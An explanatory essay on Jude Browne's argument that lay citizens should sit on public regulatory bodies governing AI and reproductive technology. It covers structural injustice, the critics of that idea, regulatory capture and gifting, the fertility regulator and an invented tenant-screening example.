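# Jude Browne's case for lay citizens in governing AI and other technologies

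## What does Jude Browne propose, and what problem is it meant to solve?

Jude Browne, a political theorist at the University of Cambridge, argues that members of the public should help govern artificial intelligence (AI) and other technologies that may change society deeply. Her proposal concerns public bodies, organisations that a state sets up and runs at a distance from its ministers, often to regulate an industry. She develops it most fully in her book *Political Responsibility and Tech Governance* (2025). Its fourth chapter, *Putting the Public into the Public Body*, calls for a radical reshaping of these bodies around what she terms "lay-centric governance". People from outside a technical field would help regulate it, to change how much weight private and public interests carry in the decisions.

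Browne makes this proposal because some of the harm connected with new technologies has no culprit. Law and everyday morality deal with harm mostly by finding out who is to blame, so they have little to offer when nobody in particular is. Browne calls such harm structural injustice, a term she takes from the American political theorist Iris Marion Young. It means serious disadvantage that many people and institutions produce while acting within accepted laws and norms.

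Browne argues that public bodies should adopt some features of mini-publics while keeping their own powers as regulators. Mini-publics include citizens' assemblies, which several countries have used to get advice on hard questions from citizens picked by lot. Her fourth chapter has a section headed "The Mini-public and Its Limits", followed by one on "The Public Body". Lay people inside a regulator would take part in its work, beyond the advisory role they have in a citizens' assembly.

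### Public bodies, lay members and mini-publics

Public bodies do much of the work of a modern state. In *The Regulatory Gift* (2020), an article on regulatory reform in Britain, Browne borrows a description from the political scientists Dommett and Flinders, in which a small core of government departments is surrounded by a vast range of organisations that carry out policy at arm's length from elected politicians. The British call these organisations quangos, short for quasi-autonomous non-governmental organisations, and the term is usually disparaging. One 2011 law affected some 900 regulatory public bodies. The public body that recurs in Browne's work is the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, which regulates fertility treatment and embryo research in the United Kingdom.

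Regulators' distance from ministers is a known weakness. Unelected people wield public power and spend public money, and elected politicians have only loose control over them, which scholars of regulation call a democratic deficit. Browne reports that many who study these bodies still regard them as a necessary evil because regulation has become so technical. Distance can also be a strength. Anthony Bertelli, who writes on public administration, endorsed Browne's book, arguing that independence from politics gives regulators a way to understand public interests accurately and avoid capture by the technology industry. Lay members would change the mix of outlooks among the unelected, but they would not cure the democratic deficit in any simple way, since nobody elects them either.

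A lay member is a person who takes part in governing a field without being a professional in it. Who counts as lay depends on the field, so a retired judge would be a lay member of a fertility regulator but an insider on a body that oversees lawyers. Lay members can be chosen through an application and interview or by lottery, so a regulator's lay members may not be a cross-section of the population at all.

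A mini-public, by contrast, aims for such a cross-section. It is a small group of citizens, usually chosen by lot to reflect the population, that learns about an issue, discusses it and makes recommendations. Researchers disagree on the definition, but most would require members who mirror the people the issue affects and structured discussion led by independent facilitators. The citizens' assembly is the large version, often with about 100 members who meet over several weekends.

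An assembly usually goes through these steps:

1. **Selection by lot.** The organisers settle the question and draw people at random. They then balance the group by characteristics such as age and sex, and sometimes by attitude to the issue.
2. **Learning.** Members read briefing material and question speakers, who may be experts, campaigners or people with a direct interest in the outcome.
3. **Discussion.** Facilitators help members to listen to one another and to give reasons that people with other views could accept.
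4. **Recommendation.** The members settle their advice by consensus or by a vote, and the organisers pass it to a legislature, a government or the wider public.

Ireland is the best-known case, and Browne discusses it at some length. In 2016 the Irish parliament set up an assembly that examined the country's constitutional ban on abortion, among other subjects, and recommended change. A parliamentary committee then took up the matter, and voters removed the ban in a 2018 referendum. The assembly clearly mattered, but it had no power over the constitution, and its advice took effect only because politicians and then voters acted on it. A regulator of AI or fertility clinics, by contrast, makes a stream of decisions over many years, none of which goes to a referendum.

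### How Browne arrived at the proposal

According to her University of Cambridge profile, Browne heads the Department of Politics and International Studies and is Frankopan Director of the Centre for Gender Studies, though she is on leave from the Centre while she runs the department. She has researched both regulators and structural injustice, and her 2025 book brings the two together.

The work on regulators came first. *The Regulatory Gift*, published in *Regulation & Governance* in 2020, introduced the idea of regulatory gifting, in which a government openly weakens or redirects regulators to benefit industry and presents this as good for the public. The fertility authority was the article's main example of how such a reform can go wrong.

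The other line appeared in print from 2023, starting with Browne's chapter on AI and structural injustice in *Feminist AI*, a collection she edited with Stephen Cave, Eleanor Drage and Kerry McInerney. The book came out of a Cambridge project on gender and technology, which the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence describes as a collaboration between academia and industry that ran from 2020 to 2022. In a 2025 review of the book, Ericka Johnson of Linköping University named Browne's chapter as one of four that would be especially useful for teaching.

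Also in 2023, Browne published an article on "untraceability", the impossibility of linking a particular agent's action to a particular structural harm. A version appeared in 2024 as a chapter, *The Untraceability of Structural Injustice*, in a volume she edited with the political theorist Maeve McKeown. Later that year she discussed regulators and structural injustice together in a chapter on "the regulatory public body landscape" for *Structural Injustice and the Law*, a collection edited by Virginia Mantouvalou and Jonathan Wolff.

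*Political Responsibility and Tech Governance* draws on all of these. After a first chapter on the theory, Browne gives one chapter to AI and one to what she calls Repro-tech, reproductive and genetic technologies such as egg freezing, the genetic testing of embryos and gene editing. The pairing is useful because Britain has governed the two so differently. Fertility medicine has had a dedicated statutory regulator since the early 1990s. For AI, in the period Browne covers, British governments preferred a non-statutory approach and voluntary codes, which they justified as good for innovation. She is now preparing another book, *Lay Governance*, with P. Parvin.

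### Sandy's search for a flat

Young died in 2006, and her last book, *Responsibility for Justice*, appeared in 2011. It has become the central text on structural injustice, and its best-remembered example is the story of Sandy.

Browne retells the story of Sandy, a single mother who needs to rent a flat within a reasonable journey of her job and her children's school. The obstacles Browne lists are rising rents, stagnant wages, dwindling job opportunities, costly childcare and commuting, and the preferences of other people looking for homes and of the developers who build them. Sandy acts sensibly, but she and her children still end up facing homelessness.

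Sandy's predicament results largely from people pursuing ordinary private aims by lawful means, most of whom have never heard of her. A developer builds the flats that promise the best return, a landlord charges the market rent, a couple with two salaries take the place she could nearly afford, and an employer pays the going wage. Young allowed that there may also be real wrongdoing, perhaps by a nasty landlord or through a negligent housing policy, but she argued that punishing it would leave most of Sandy's predicament unexplained and in place.

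Young called this an injustice because Sandy's case is part of a pattern. She took what she termed a structural point of view, which means identifying a society's main social positions and asking how they relate to one another. Many other people share Sandy's position and face the same danger. The arrangements that close off her options widen those of people in other positions, who earn income from rising rents. Browne calls the result "a sort of wrong without wrongdoing", and in a footnote she compares it with a reversed version of Adam Smith's invisible hand. Private conduct that nobody could object to adds up to a public harm, whereas in Smith's account private greed adds up, through the market, to a public benefit.

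Young invented Sandy's story to isolate one kind of wrong from others. It shows that someone can be seriously disadvantaged without anyone being at fault, and that this is easy to recognise. We cannot infer from it how much of the hardship in a real city is of this kind, and most real cases will also involve some fault.

### What the liability model leaves out

Young contrasted structural injustice with what she called the liability model, which assigns responsibility by tracing a harm to an agent who is legally or morally answerable for it. An investigator follows clear rules of evidence to find the person, firm or institution whose conduct caused the harm, and weighs that agent's intentions and motives as well as the consequences. If the investigator establishes the connection, a sanction or some other remedy follows.

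Browne explains that the model has a legal branch, for breaches of the law, and a moral branch, for conduct that falls short of what people in a given time and place expect of one another. It also covers harm that an agent caused unintentionally or indirectly, and it can hold people answerable because of an office they hold. Young wanted to keep the model because she thought that a legal system could not do without it and that it respects people by judging them as individuals.

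It fails in Sandy's case because, although nearly everyone contributes to the housing market, nobody can show that a particular landlord or employer caused this family's homelessness. Without that link, there is no defendant to sue and no fair way to divide compensation among millions of contributors. Young concluded that all those who take part in the process share a different kind of responsibility, a political one, which implies no guilt but requires them to act with others against the injustice.

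### From housing to technology

Young did not write about the governance of technology. Browne says in her book's first chapter, *The Problem of Structural Injustice*, that she starts from Young because Young's theory exposes the limits of a politics built on liability. She says most current thinking about governing technology also relies on liability.

AI can cause both sorts of harm, which Browne's chapter on AI calls "liability based" and "structural". Software that screens job applicants could cause the first. If it marks down women, a rejected applicant may have a claim against the employer or the supplier, even if the claim is hard to prove. Automation, which the chapter also discusses, could cause the second. If hundreds of firms each lawfully hand a few tasks to software, an occupation may, within some years, no longer support the people who trained for it. Those people would be in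 roughly Sandy's position, because it is hard to see whom they could sue.

A less obvious case comes from reproductive technology. Some multinational companies pay for their employees to freeze their eggs, and Browne examines the social effects of the practice as well as each woman's choice. An employee who accepts the offer may be glad of it, and the company has wronged nobody. But if many employers do the same, the expected age for having children could gradually rise, and a woman who would rather not wait may find that her career suffers. A regulator that checks whether clinics are safe and their patients well informed would have no reason to consider these wider effects.

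If people and firms pursuing lawful private aims together produce structural injustice, a state that wants to prevent it has to act on the background conditions under which they pursue those aims. Browne holds that states have the coordinating power to do this but will not make the necessary decisions given their current relationship with the technology industry. She therefore focuses on who sits inside the regulator, because she wants to change whose interests count within governance itself. She presents this as one essential approach and concedes that no simple political solution is in sight.

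A government could fully accept Browne's diagnosis and still respond with stricter statutes, or with expert regulators who have no ties to industry. To justify lay members, she needs the further claim that people from outside a field will press the public interest where professionals and ministers do not. She also needs readers to accept the first step of her argument, that what happens to Sandy is an injustice and not just bad luck.

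## Why should harm that is nobody's fault be a matter for the public?

In Browne's view, people who together keep an injustice going share a responsibility to change it, even if none of them has done anything wrong. She argues for this in *The Untraceability of Structural Injustice*, her chapter in Browne and McKeown's *What Is Structural Injustice?* (2024). She takes untraceability, a theme that runs through Young's unfinished last book, and makes it the defining feature of structural injustice. She admits that this makes her account stricter than Young's.

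The argument goes roughly like this:

1. People, groups and institutions do countless things that law and custom permit, such as renting a home, travelling to work or developing a product. Browne calls these structural actions when they may feed an injustice by routes too tangled to follow.
2. Together, such actions put some people at a serious disadvantage, but nobody can trace one person's harm to one participant's act.
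3. The liability model needs that link, so it cannot deal with the harm.
4. The disadvantage is still an injustice, because it comes from routine and often predictable social processes. It is not a stroke of bad luck.
5. Everyone who contributes to those processes therefore shares political responsibility for the result, because of what they do and not simply because they belong to the society.
6. No individual can create an alternative to the ordinary practices of daily life, so the remedy has to work at the level of the whole society. It may include new legal duties that everyone must obey, whether or not anyone has found them at fault.

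The philosopher Jeffrey Reiman disputes the claim that such disadvantage is an injustice. He argues that Young had no theory of justice and so could not tell an injustice from a misfortune, and that perhaps other people owe Sandy only the help they owe any innocent sufferer. Browne replies that Reiman overlooks how our own actions have contributed to the conditions that trap Sandy, which makes our relation to Sandy different from pity for a stranger.

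That explains why contributors have more reason to act than bystanders do, but not which patterns of disadvantage are unjust. A fair competition for jobs also routinely and predictably produces losers. In their chapter *AI and Structural Injustice*, Himmelreich and Lim defend a structural approach to governing AI. They treat the concept of structural injustice as combining structural explanation with a theory of justice. Browne's argument seems to need a theory of justice too.

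### How far can blame reach?

Most of the critics Browne answers accept that Sandy suffers an injustice but think blame can explain more of it. Madison Powers and Ruth Faden think Young separates blameless from blameworthy cases too neatly. They count human trafficking, police misconduct and voter suppression as structural injustices. Browne agrees that these wrongs are connected to structural processes, since economic insecurity drives people into exploitative situations. But she argues that trafficking is a traceable wrong and belongs under the liability model.

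The reply establishes how to classify the trafficker, but it does not show that anyone can separate the two elements in a real case, which Browne grants may be difficult. It also makes her concept narrower than the one many of her colleagues use. In *What is Structural Injustice?*, a review of the volume, Jugov (2025) gives examples from the literature, including global labour exploitation, structural racism and sexism. These all involve many identifiable wrongdoers. Browne knows that she is departing from this usage, and sees political merit in a sharper distinction.

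Christian Barry and Kate Macdonald, who write about consumers' responsibility for bad working conditions, object that Young defined liability too narrowly. Suppose ten people push a rock down a hill and it crushes a car, although any five of them could have moved it. No single push was necessary, yet all ten are liable. Browne agrees that they are liable but says Young's account already covers them, because it includes strict liability, under which the law can hold people answerable for damage they neither intended nor could control. The ten are also easy to identify, and they did something plainly wrong. Sandy's case is more like one in which a million walkers each loosen a little soil on a hillside until it slides onto a house.

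Browne says that the most difficult challenge to Young's view she has met comes from Andrea Sangiovanni's work. He imagines a man wired to a torture machine with fifty million switches, each worked by a different person. No single switch makes a difference the man can feel, but together they cause him severe pain. Each switch also turns on its user's house lights. The users know they are adding to the torture, and they can light their homes harmlessly only if they organise to rewire the network.

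Sangiovanni, who adapts the case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, thinks that people who carry on regardless treat the victim as an inferior. On this view, structural injustice is a form of indirect discrimination, in which seemingly neutral conduct disadvantages a particular group, and the liability model covers it after all. Barry and Macdonald reach a similar conclusion by asking whether a person could have foreseen the harm and avoided it without great sacrifice.

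Browne makes two replies. The first is that torture is far from the ordinary life Young was describing. The second is that the wires run straight from each switch to the victim, so we know who is contributing and how they could stop. Someone who needs a home in an expensive city cannot trace who contributes to the harm in this way, and has no reasonable alternative to renting.

The point about the wires is good, but the point about alternatives is weaker, because Sangiovanni's householders have no individual alternative either, except going without light. They have to organise, which is what Browne asks of citizens. Browne also describes the householders as ignorant at first, although in the version she quotes they know what the switches do. The main difference between the cases, then, is how much people can find out about their connection to the harm, and that can change over time.

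### Rosa and the liability scale problem

Martha Nussbaum, who wrote the foreword to *Responsibility for Justice*, doubts that Young can keep guilt out of political responsibility. She argues that a person who ought to act against an injustice is guilty if the time for acting passes and they have not acted.

Browne answers with the story of Rosa, who rents a house in the London suburbs with her partner and children because she has to be within reach of her job in the centre. Some people in London are homeless. Rosa could campaign for affordable housing and persuade others to join her, which Browne thinks would be well worth doing. But suppose Rosa does no more than vote for politicians who promise to tackle homelessness. Nobody could trace a particular person's homelessness to her tenancy, because family poverty, failing schools, abusive relationships and mental illness may all have played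 a part.

Homelessness in London is one of a great many structural injustices to which Rosa's daily life may contribute, and their number is a problem even for a reader who thinks she is at fault. Browne asks how many of them Rosa should actively take up, and suggests figures from 2,000 to 20,000. If neglecting a responsibility always makes a person guilty, the answer has to be all of them. Browne calls this the liability scale problem and says it would make politics impossible.

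The problem defeats the demand that Rosa act on every injustice she contributes to, but Nussbaum could make a more modest claim. Someone who has the time and money to help but never acts against any injustice does seem to have failed at something. Young herself wrote that people must carry out their responsibilities, though they may decide how.

Browne's alternative is imperfect responsibility, which lets each person decide which injustices to act on and how. She develops the idea from a passing remark by Reiman about imperfect duty, and compares it with the economist Amartya Sen's view of human rights. Sen argues that no one can do everything needed to secure everyone's rights, but that we should still consider what difference we can make and then choose sensibly. For Browne, what people should do depends on their position and resources. Often it will be little or nothing, and sometimes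 concerted action on one issue.

This flexibility also protects the victims. Sandy takes part in the housing market, so a strict duty on all contributors would fall on her too, and Browne cites Tamara Jugov and Lea Ypi's warning against duties that victims could meet only by sacrificing a great deal. But almost anyone can claim to have met a responsibility this flexible. Browne sets no minimum, and it is not clear whether Rosa's vote is enough.

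### When a harm becomes traceable

Young separated political responsibility for structural injustice from legal and moral responsibility for wrongdoing. Browne disagrees, and treats political responsibility as a stage that comes before both. Her example is the Swedish activist Greta Thunberg, who told leaders at a United Nations climate conference in 2018 that change was coming whether they liked it or not. Thunberg wants whole societies to live differently, but she also wants particular companies and states to stop doing things we already know are destructive. She uses political action partly to get more conduct treated as blameworthy.

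On this view, a harm can move from one category to the other. Browne quotes the broadcaster David Attenborough, who said in 2019 that fifty years earlier "we didn't know that we were changing the climate", and she adds that we could not have known. Scientists then developed tools to link everyday activity to its effects. Once people could see the link, some conduct, such as recycling plastic, became morally expected. Campaigning and political debate can then turn an expectation into law, as with bans on some uses of plastic.

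Traceability looks more like a matter of degree than Browne's definition allows. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 that carbon dioxide from burning coal could warm the planet, and scientific advisers warned the American president about it in 1965. Scientists can attribute warming to emissions and estimate a large oil company's share, but they still cannot say whose car journey caused a particular flood. Governments have regulated car exhausts without waiting for proof about individual drivers.

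Until a link is established, people have to work with informed guesses. In *Political Responsibility & Tech Governance*, Browne calls this structural speculation, which means thinking about how social structures connect our actions to harms that nobody can yet trace. She discusses it alongside thoughtlessness, the philosopher Hannah Arendt's term for following routines without thinking about what one is doing. Rosa would be speculating if she asked why so many jobs are in central London, or who can no longer afford her street. Her guesses might lead researchers to a connection they can test, or they might never get beyond what Browne calls "a dim perception". Browne thinks the public should try to change harmful structures in either case.

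Browne points out that machine learning, in which software finds patterns in large amounts of data, can reveal consequences of our behaviour that nobody could see before. But she suggests that the connections between behaviour and its consequences may become harder to trace when we hand tasks over to deep neural networks, which are programs that learn by adjusting vast numbers of internal settings. Even their makers often struggle to explain why one gave a particular answer.

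Opaque software produces untraceability in Browne's sense only when it also hides whose conduct led to which harm, for example when many organisations' systems act on one another's outputs. If a bank refuses someone a loan on the advice of a neural network, the law could hold the bank answerable for the decision even if nobody understands the network.

### A biased hiring tool and a vanishing occupation

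In *Artificial Intelligence and Ground Truth*, the AI chapter of her book, Browne (2025) says that rules that identify or deter those at fault, such as the European Union's AI Act, are vital for combating injustice. But she objects that they leave out structural effects, which receive too little political thought.

Fault-based rules can address some harms, such as bias in recruitment software. Browne discusses a tool that Amazon built and then abandoned after finding that it marked down women. An investigator who suspects a tool of this bias can give it pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's sex and compare the scores. She can then ask who chose the data the tool learned from and who decided to rely on it. Even if the supplier and the employer blame each other, she has only two parties to investigate.

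Having someone to blame does not guarantee a remedy. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, told a committee of the UK Parliament that Britain had no regulator for AI in employment or recruitment. A government could close that gap in enforcement by ordinary means, without any theory of structural injustice.

A translator, for example, might see her income halve in five years. Some of her clients now use translation software, and others have gone to agencies that use it and charge less. Readers put up with slightly rougher text because it is cheap. Her competitors work faster with the software and have cut their prices, so she has started using it herself to keep up. If any one of these people had acted differently, she would be hardly any better off. A test with paired CVs would not help her, because nobody has treated her worse than anyone else.

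Her case fits Browne's description of structural injustice in most respects, including the victim's own contribution to it. It is less certain that she has suffered an injustice. New machinery has ended many occupations, and a society that retrained her and shared the gains might not have wronged her. The case for injustice is stronger if the losses repeatedly fall on people in weak positions while others keep the benefits, but that judgment already depends on a theory of justice.

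### McKeown's case for blaming the powerful

Maeve McKeown accepts that injustice can be structural but thinks that Young paid too little attention to power. In McKeown's chapter, which comes just before Browne's, structures reward some choices and penalise others without dictating any of them. A landlord who asks for less rent loses money, but he can ask for less. McKeown sorts structural injustice by what powerful agents could do about it:

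| Type | What powerful agents could do | McKeown's example |
|---|---|---|
| Pure | No one foresees the injustice or has the capacity to remedy it | Climate change, as a possible case |
| Avoidable | They could foresee and remedy it, but fail to | Housing deprivation |
| Deliberate | They could remedy it, but keep it going because they benefit | Sweatshop labour |

On this account, agents who could relieve an injustice but do not, or who deliberately keep it going, bear moral responsibility and may deserve blame. McKeown doubts that pure cases exist, and counts even Sandy's predicament as avoidable because remedies are known. McKeown's example, from the sociologist Matthew Desmond's study of eviction, is legal aid for tenants. In American housing courts, 90 per cent of landlords have lawyers, compared with 10 per cent of tenants. A legal aid programme in the South Bronx between 2005 and 2008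 prevented eviction in 86 per cent of its cases.

This is a more serious challenge to Browne than the rock or the switches. McKeown asks who could relieve an injustice, and we can often answer that without knowing who caused it, so being unable to trace the cause is no defence. The liability scale problem doesn't excuse a housing ministry either, since the ministry has the staff, the money and the job of dealing with housing. Browne acknowledges in a footnote that the two accounts are in tension. She could say that a government's failure to act is a traceable wrong, to be handled under the liability model, and that only the remainder is structural. But if McKeown is right that pure cases are rare, the remainder may be small.

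Applying McKeown's chapter to AI companies goes beyond her own claims, because the chapter is not about AI. Job losses from automation are foreseeable in general, so the companies could not claim to be surprised by them. How much they could help is less clear. A developer would do little for the translator by withdrawing its translation software if its rivals sold something similar, but it could publish figures on which tasks its customers are automating, or help to pay for retraining. If it could make a real difference and did nothing, the injustice would be avoidable and the company would be morally responsible, along with the government. If it lobbied against protection for displaced workers so that it could keep profiting from their weak position, the injustice would begin to look deliberate. A café owner who uses the same software to translate her menu would not be to blame in either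 of these ways.

The difference matters because shared responsibility can be convenient for large companies. The Tech Policy Press commentary *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability* warns that focusing on individual responsibility for AI's harms obscures systemic failures. Browne does not blame individuals, and she wants to keep liability for real wrongdoing. Still, if everyone who takes part is responsible, a company with billions to spend can present itself as one contributor among millions. Adding something like McKeown's principle would make her argument safer.

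### Who should act on a shared responsibility?

Browne's chapter supports collective action but leaves open who should decide what to do. Thinkers with similar worries have given different answers. Browne notes that the sociologist Max Weber, who feared the unintended consequences of private conduct, put his hopes in professional politicians with a strong sense of responsibility for results, while Young and Arendt put theirs in civil society.

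Browne's case for lay citizens also relies on the claim that they will press the public interest. Structural speculation suggests a second premise, about knowledge. Guessing well at how structures work requires some idea of what they are like for people in many different positions. Browne cites Jugov and Ypi's proposal that people develop this awareness by telling stories, including those of the victims. A group that included a translator, a tenant and a warehouse worker might suspect connections that a group of engineers would not think of.

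When nobody can establish the causal links behind a harm, experts have no findings about them and so have less claim to decide alone. This gives some support to involving lay people. But lay people can't see the links either, so they would have to improve the guesses in practice, and only experience can show whether they do.

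## How would lay citizens take part in regulating technology?

Browne distrusts how technology is regulated now because industry can win over its regulators and governments can deliberately weaken them. Lay members look like a reasonable defence against industry's influence, but they are much less useful against a government that wants to weaken regulators.

### Capture and gifting

Regulatory capture happens when an industry steers its regulator away from the public interest. Bribery is the crudest method, but most researchers now study subtler ones. Browne quotes Mervyn King, governor of the Bank of England during the 2008 financial crisis, whose complaint about capture concerned the "sheer weight of resources, time and legal efforts" that banks put into persuading regulators that the banks were complying with the rules.

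Scholars use the term "information capture" for cases where regulators cannot follow an industry's technical detail and come to depend on its experts. In cultural capture, regulators work and socialise with the people they regulate until they see things the same way. Both are easy to imagine in AI, where companies employ many of the people who understand the most advanced systems.

In regulatory gifting it is the government that openly weakens regulators, often across the whole economy. Industry praises the policy, which helps the government to look competent. Browne identifies four features, and finds all of them in the British reforms of the 2010s:

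| Feature | Meaning | Britain in the 2010s |
|---|---|---|
| Public narrative | The government openly sides with industry | Ministers attacked "red tape", and officials used the slogan "Government is open for business" |
| Reduction objective | The government wants less regulation, on the ground that it holds back the economy | Ministers set targets for cutting what regulation cost businesses |
| Corrective justification | The government presents the cuts as a cure for regulators' failings | Ministers promised less waste and more accountability |
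| Dynamic function | New requirements go on changing how regulators behave | Regulators had to consider growth and offset new costs |

By then, politicians of all parties thought Britain had too many regulatory public bodies, at about 900. The Public Bodies Act of 2011 let ministers abolish, merge or alter them without a full parliamentary debate on each, although Parliament had created many of them after long deliberation. By 2015 the government had abolished 290 and merged another 165 into fewer than 70. It estimated the savings at £3 billion.

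A 2015 law required the surviving regulators to take account of the desirability of economic growth. Under the "one in, two out" rule, a regulator whose new rules cost businesses £1 also had to find them £2 in savings elsewhere, which the government raised to £3 in 2016. Browne accepts that such reforms sometimes serve the public by saving money or encouraging innovation, but she objects that they can change a regulator's purpose. An official who has to offset every new cost to business has a reason to leave a harm unregulated, even when a new rule would be well founded.

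### The fertility regulator as a model

The regulator Browne most admires grew out of the debate over in vitro fertilisation (IVF). After the first IVF birth in 1978, the British government asked a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock to consider how to regulate the new techniques. The committee's 1984 report, the Warnock Report, called for an authority independent of government, health authorities and research institutions. Scientists and doctors would have a significant place on it, but the report also called for "substantial lay representation" and required a lay chair. Otherwise, the committee thought, the public would not trust the authority to resist sectional interests.

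Parliament created the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) in 1990, and the law still keeps professionals in the minority. Ministers appoint the members. People who have been doctors or have worked with human embryos cannot be chair or deputy chair, and they must make up at least a third but fewer than half of the other members.

The HFEA's board is not much like a citizens' assembly. According to HFEA's *Meet our Authority members*, the chair in 2026 is Julia Chain, a lawyer who has run large firms. Her deputy is a former television documentary maker who has sat on the boards of several other regulators. Their colleagues include a retired bishop, a professor of medical law and the founder of two fertility businesses. Most members have held senior posts, and none was chosen by lottery. A board can therefore satisfy the Warnock committee's idea of lay membership without including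 anyone who has done manual work, such as a warehouse job.

The HFEA licenses and inspects fertility clinics and embryo research, and it can refuse or withdraw a licence. In 2023 it consulted on changes to its governing law. The Anscombe Bioethics Centre's *A Briefing on the Human Fertilisation & Embryology Authority (HFEA) Consultation* (2023), written in opposition, lists wider powers and an end to the duty to visit sites every two years among the proposals.

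The HFEA also advises the government, and Browne gives mitochondrial donation as an example of this working well. Mitochondria supply cells with energy and contain a little DNA, which children inherit from their mothers. To prevent serious disease, a clinic can move the nuclear DNA from an egg or embryo with unhealthy mitochondria into a donor's egg or embryo with healthy ones. Newspapers wrote of "three parent babies". The HFEA set up expert groups and consulted the public, including religious bodies and local discussion groups, and then recommended allowing the technique under strict regulation. Parliament changed the law in 2015.

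Browne attributes this to confidence in the consultation and in the HFEA's ability to police the technique. The episode is good evidence that a trusted regulator can help a country make a controversial decision. It is weaker evidence that lay members help, because nobody can separate their influence from that of the experts, the consultation and the debate in Parliament.

By then the HFEA had nearly been abolished. The government had planned to use the 2011 Act to close it and transfer its work to the Care Quality Commission, the general regulator of health and social care in England. Opponents in the House of Lords pointed out that Parliament had spent more than 100 hours debating the laws behind the HFEA. It survived, but then had to justify its existence in a review at least once every three years.

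The HFEA was also under financial pressure. In 2015/16 it got 79 per cent of its income, about £4.2 million, from fees paid by the clinics and research establishments it regulated. It was running a deficit and had frozen recruitment. It needed more money from the clinics but also had to show that it did not burden them. Its board thought that a duty to promote growth would upset the balance it had struck between science and society's concerns about science. These pressures strained the regulator, but Browne does not point to a bad decision that resulted, so the case supports her warning better than it would support a claim that gifting had already harmed patients.

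Copying the HFEA's membership rules would not be enough, because Browne describes the HFEA's remit as limited to liability. A regulator can protect the public in a minimal sense by keeping out unsafe treatment, corrupt practitioners and false advertising. Most of the industry wants that too, because frightened customers stay away. Browne thinks regulators should also anticipate how the practices they oversee could change society, and advise the government on reducing any harm.

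### What the Irish assembly could lend to a regulator

Browne uses the Irish Citizens' Assembly of 2016 as an example of how to include people who would never apply to sit on a board. A polling company recruited its 99 members to match the adult population, and a Supreme Court judge chaired it. The members spent five weekends on abortion, heard from doctors, lawyers and campaigners, and voted by secret ballot. About 64 per cent wanted abortion to be lawful without restriction as to reasons, a more liberal position than many politicians had expected. In the referendum a year later, 66 per cent of voters voted to remove the constitutional ban. Although the two votes were on different questions, the members' views had evidently stayed close to the public's.

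Browne gives the public body several of the assembly's features, including structural speculation and live broadcasts of its proceedings, which let outsiders watch the reasoning as well as read the result. She also connects lay governance with plurality, Arendt's term for the fact that people differ and see their shared world from different positions.

A temporary assembly is poorly suited to speculating about technology. The effects of AI emerge over years, so the assembly will have disbanded before anyone can tell whether its guesses were right. It also has to rely on whatever information people choose to give it.

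Browne's public body would both recommend policy and use regulatory powers. She wants lay governance across whole "landscapes" of regulatory bodies, rather than a single citizens' panel for AI.

Anyone setting up such a body would have to choose between a lottery and applications. A lottery reaches people who would never put themselves forward, but they would need pay, time off work and a good deal of help at the start. Applications are simpler and tend to produce boards like the HFEA's. Voting rights matter at least as much as the selection method, because three lay members on a board of fifteen can ask awkward questions but cannot block a decision.

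### An invented case: software that screens tenants

Suppose a company sells software that scores rental applicants, and most landlords in a city have started to use it. The software, the regulator and the regulator's powers are all invented for this example.

The regulator's staff begin with the checks that any liability-based regulator would make. They find that the scores predict missed rent fairly well and that the company handles personal data lawfully. They also run the same paired test as for hiring software, varying sex and ethnic origin, and the scores match, so the software passes these checks.

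Then a lay member who once fell behind with her rent says that when she was looking for a flat, one landlord turned her down but the next accepted her. She asks whether someone with a bad score would still be able to find another landlord who would accept them.

A statistician on the staff works out the answer to her question. Suppose each landlord refuses 30 per cent of applicants, and a person applies to five landlords. If the landlords judge independently, the chance of five refusals is 0.3 to the fifth power, or about 1 in 400. If all five use the same score with the same cut-off, anyone who fails once fails every time, so the chance is 30 per cent. The chance is higher even though no landlord has become stricter, and applicants have no complaint against any of them.

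Real landlords would fall between these extremes, because they also meet applicants and set different cut-offs. The calculation shows only what could happen, so the members vote to make the company report how many people fail with every landlord they try. Meanwhile, they let it sell the software on condition that arrears more than two years old no longer count. They also advise ministers to guarantee the rent of tenants whom no private landlord will accept, which a software regulator has no power to do. The hearing is broadcast live. The members agree to review the figures in a year and to lift the condition if most of the people who failed have found homes.

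The condition could leave some tenants with clean records worse off, because landlords who know less about applicants may ask everyone for larger deposits. The members have to decide whether that is fair, and a statistician has no special authority on the point. An expert could well have raised the original question too, since computer scientists already study what happens when many institutions rely on one algorithm. Including a lay member makes it more likely that someone will raise it.

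### Where such a body could fit in Britain

In late 2026 Britain has no general AI law and no single AI regulator. Instead, existing regulators apply existing law. The tenant-screening company would answer to one regulator for its use of personal data, another for discrimination and a third for any abuse of market power. None of them is responsible for checking how many people can no longer find a home. The government's AI Security Institute tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities, but it cannot license them or forbid their release.

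One option is to add lay members to existing regulators and give each regulator a duty to consider structural effects. This is closest to Browne's idea of reshaping the whole regulatory landscape, and it would use powers that already exist. But effects that cross several fields, as in the housing case, could still be missed because no single regulator is responsible for them. A new AI regulator could handle those effects, but it would have to be set up from scratch.

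The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*, which announced a report in June 2026, describes a less ambitious recommendation, for a permanent, properly resourced citizens' assembly on AI and society. Unlike the Irish assembly, a permanent one could revisit its earlier guesses, but it would still only make recommendations. The announcement cites a 2025 Ada Lovelace Institute survey in which 60 per cent of British adults felt they had no meaningful input into government decisions about AI. Those people might be content with an assembly, or with more attentive ministers.

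### Would a government create its own obstacle?

Browne distrusts the state, but her remedy depends on it because only the state can set up a regulator with legal powers. A government that tells regulators to promote growth has little reason to create one that might slow down an industry it favours.

The HFEA's history gives some grounds for hope. Governments do sometimes create strong regulators, and this one had enough support in Parliament to survive an attempt to abolish it. But it is easier to defend an institution that works than to win approval for a new one. Parliament also set up the HFEA when fertility medicine in Britain was still small, whereas AI companies are already among the richest in the world.

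Politicians may also have selfish reasons to share power. Abortion had divided Irish parties for decades, and handing the issue to a citizens' assembly spared them some of the blame. A government facing angry voters over AI and jobs might find lay regulators useful for the same reason, but it would give them an advisory role more readily than the power to refuse a licence.

A government might also appoint lay members without giving them real influence. Lay members would fit well into a regulatory gift, because ministers could present them as a way to make quangos accountable while keeping the growth duty and cutting the budget. A board of citizens would have to obey that duty like any other board. Browne's proposal therefore needs legal protections for the body's purpose, its income and its members' tenure, although a majority in Parliament could still repeal them.

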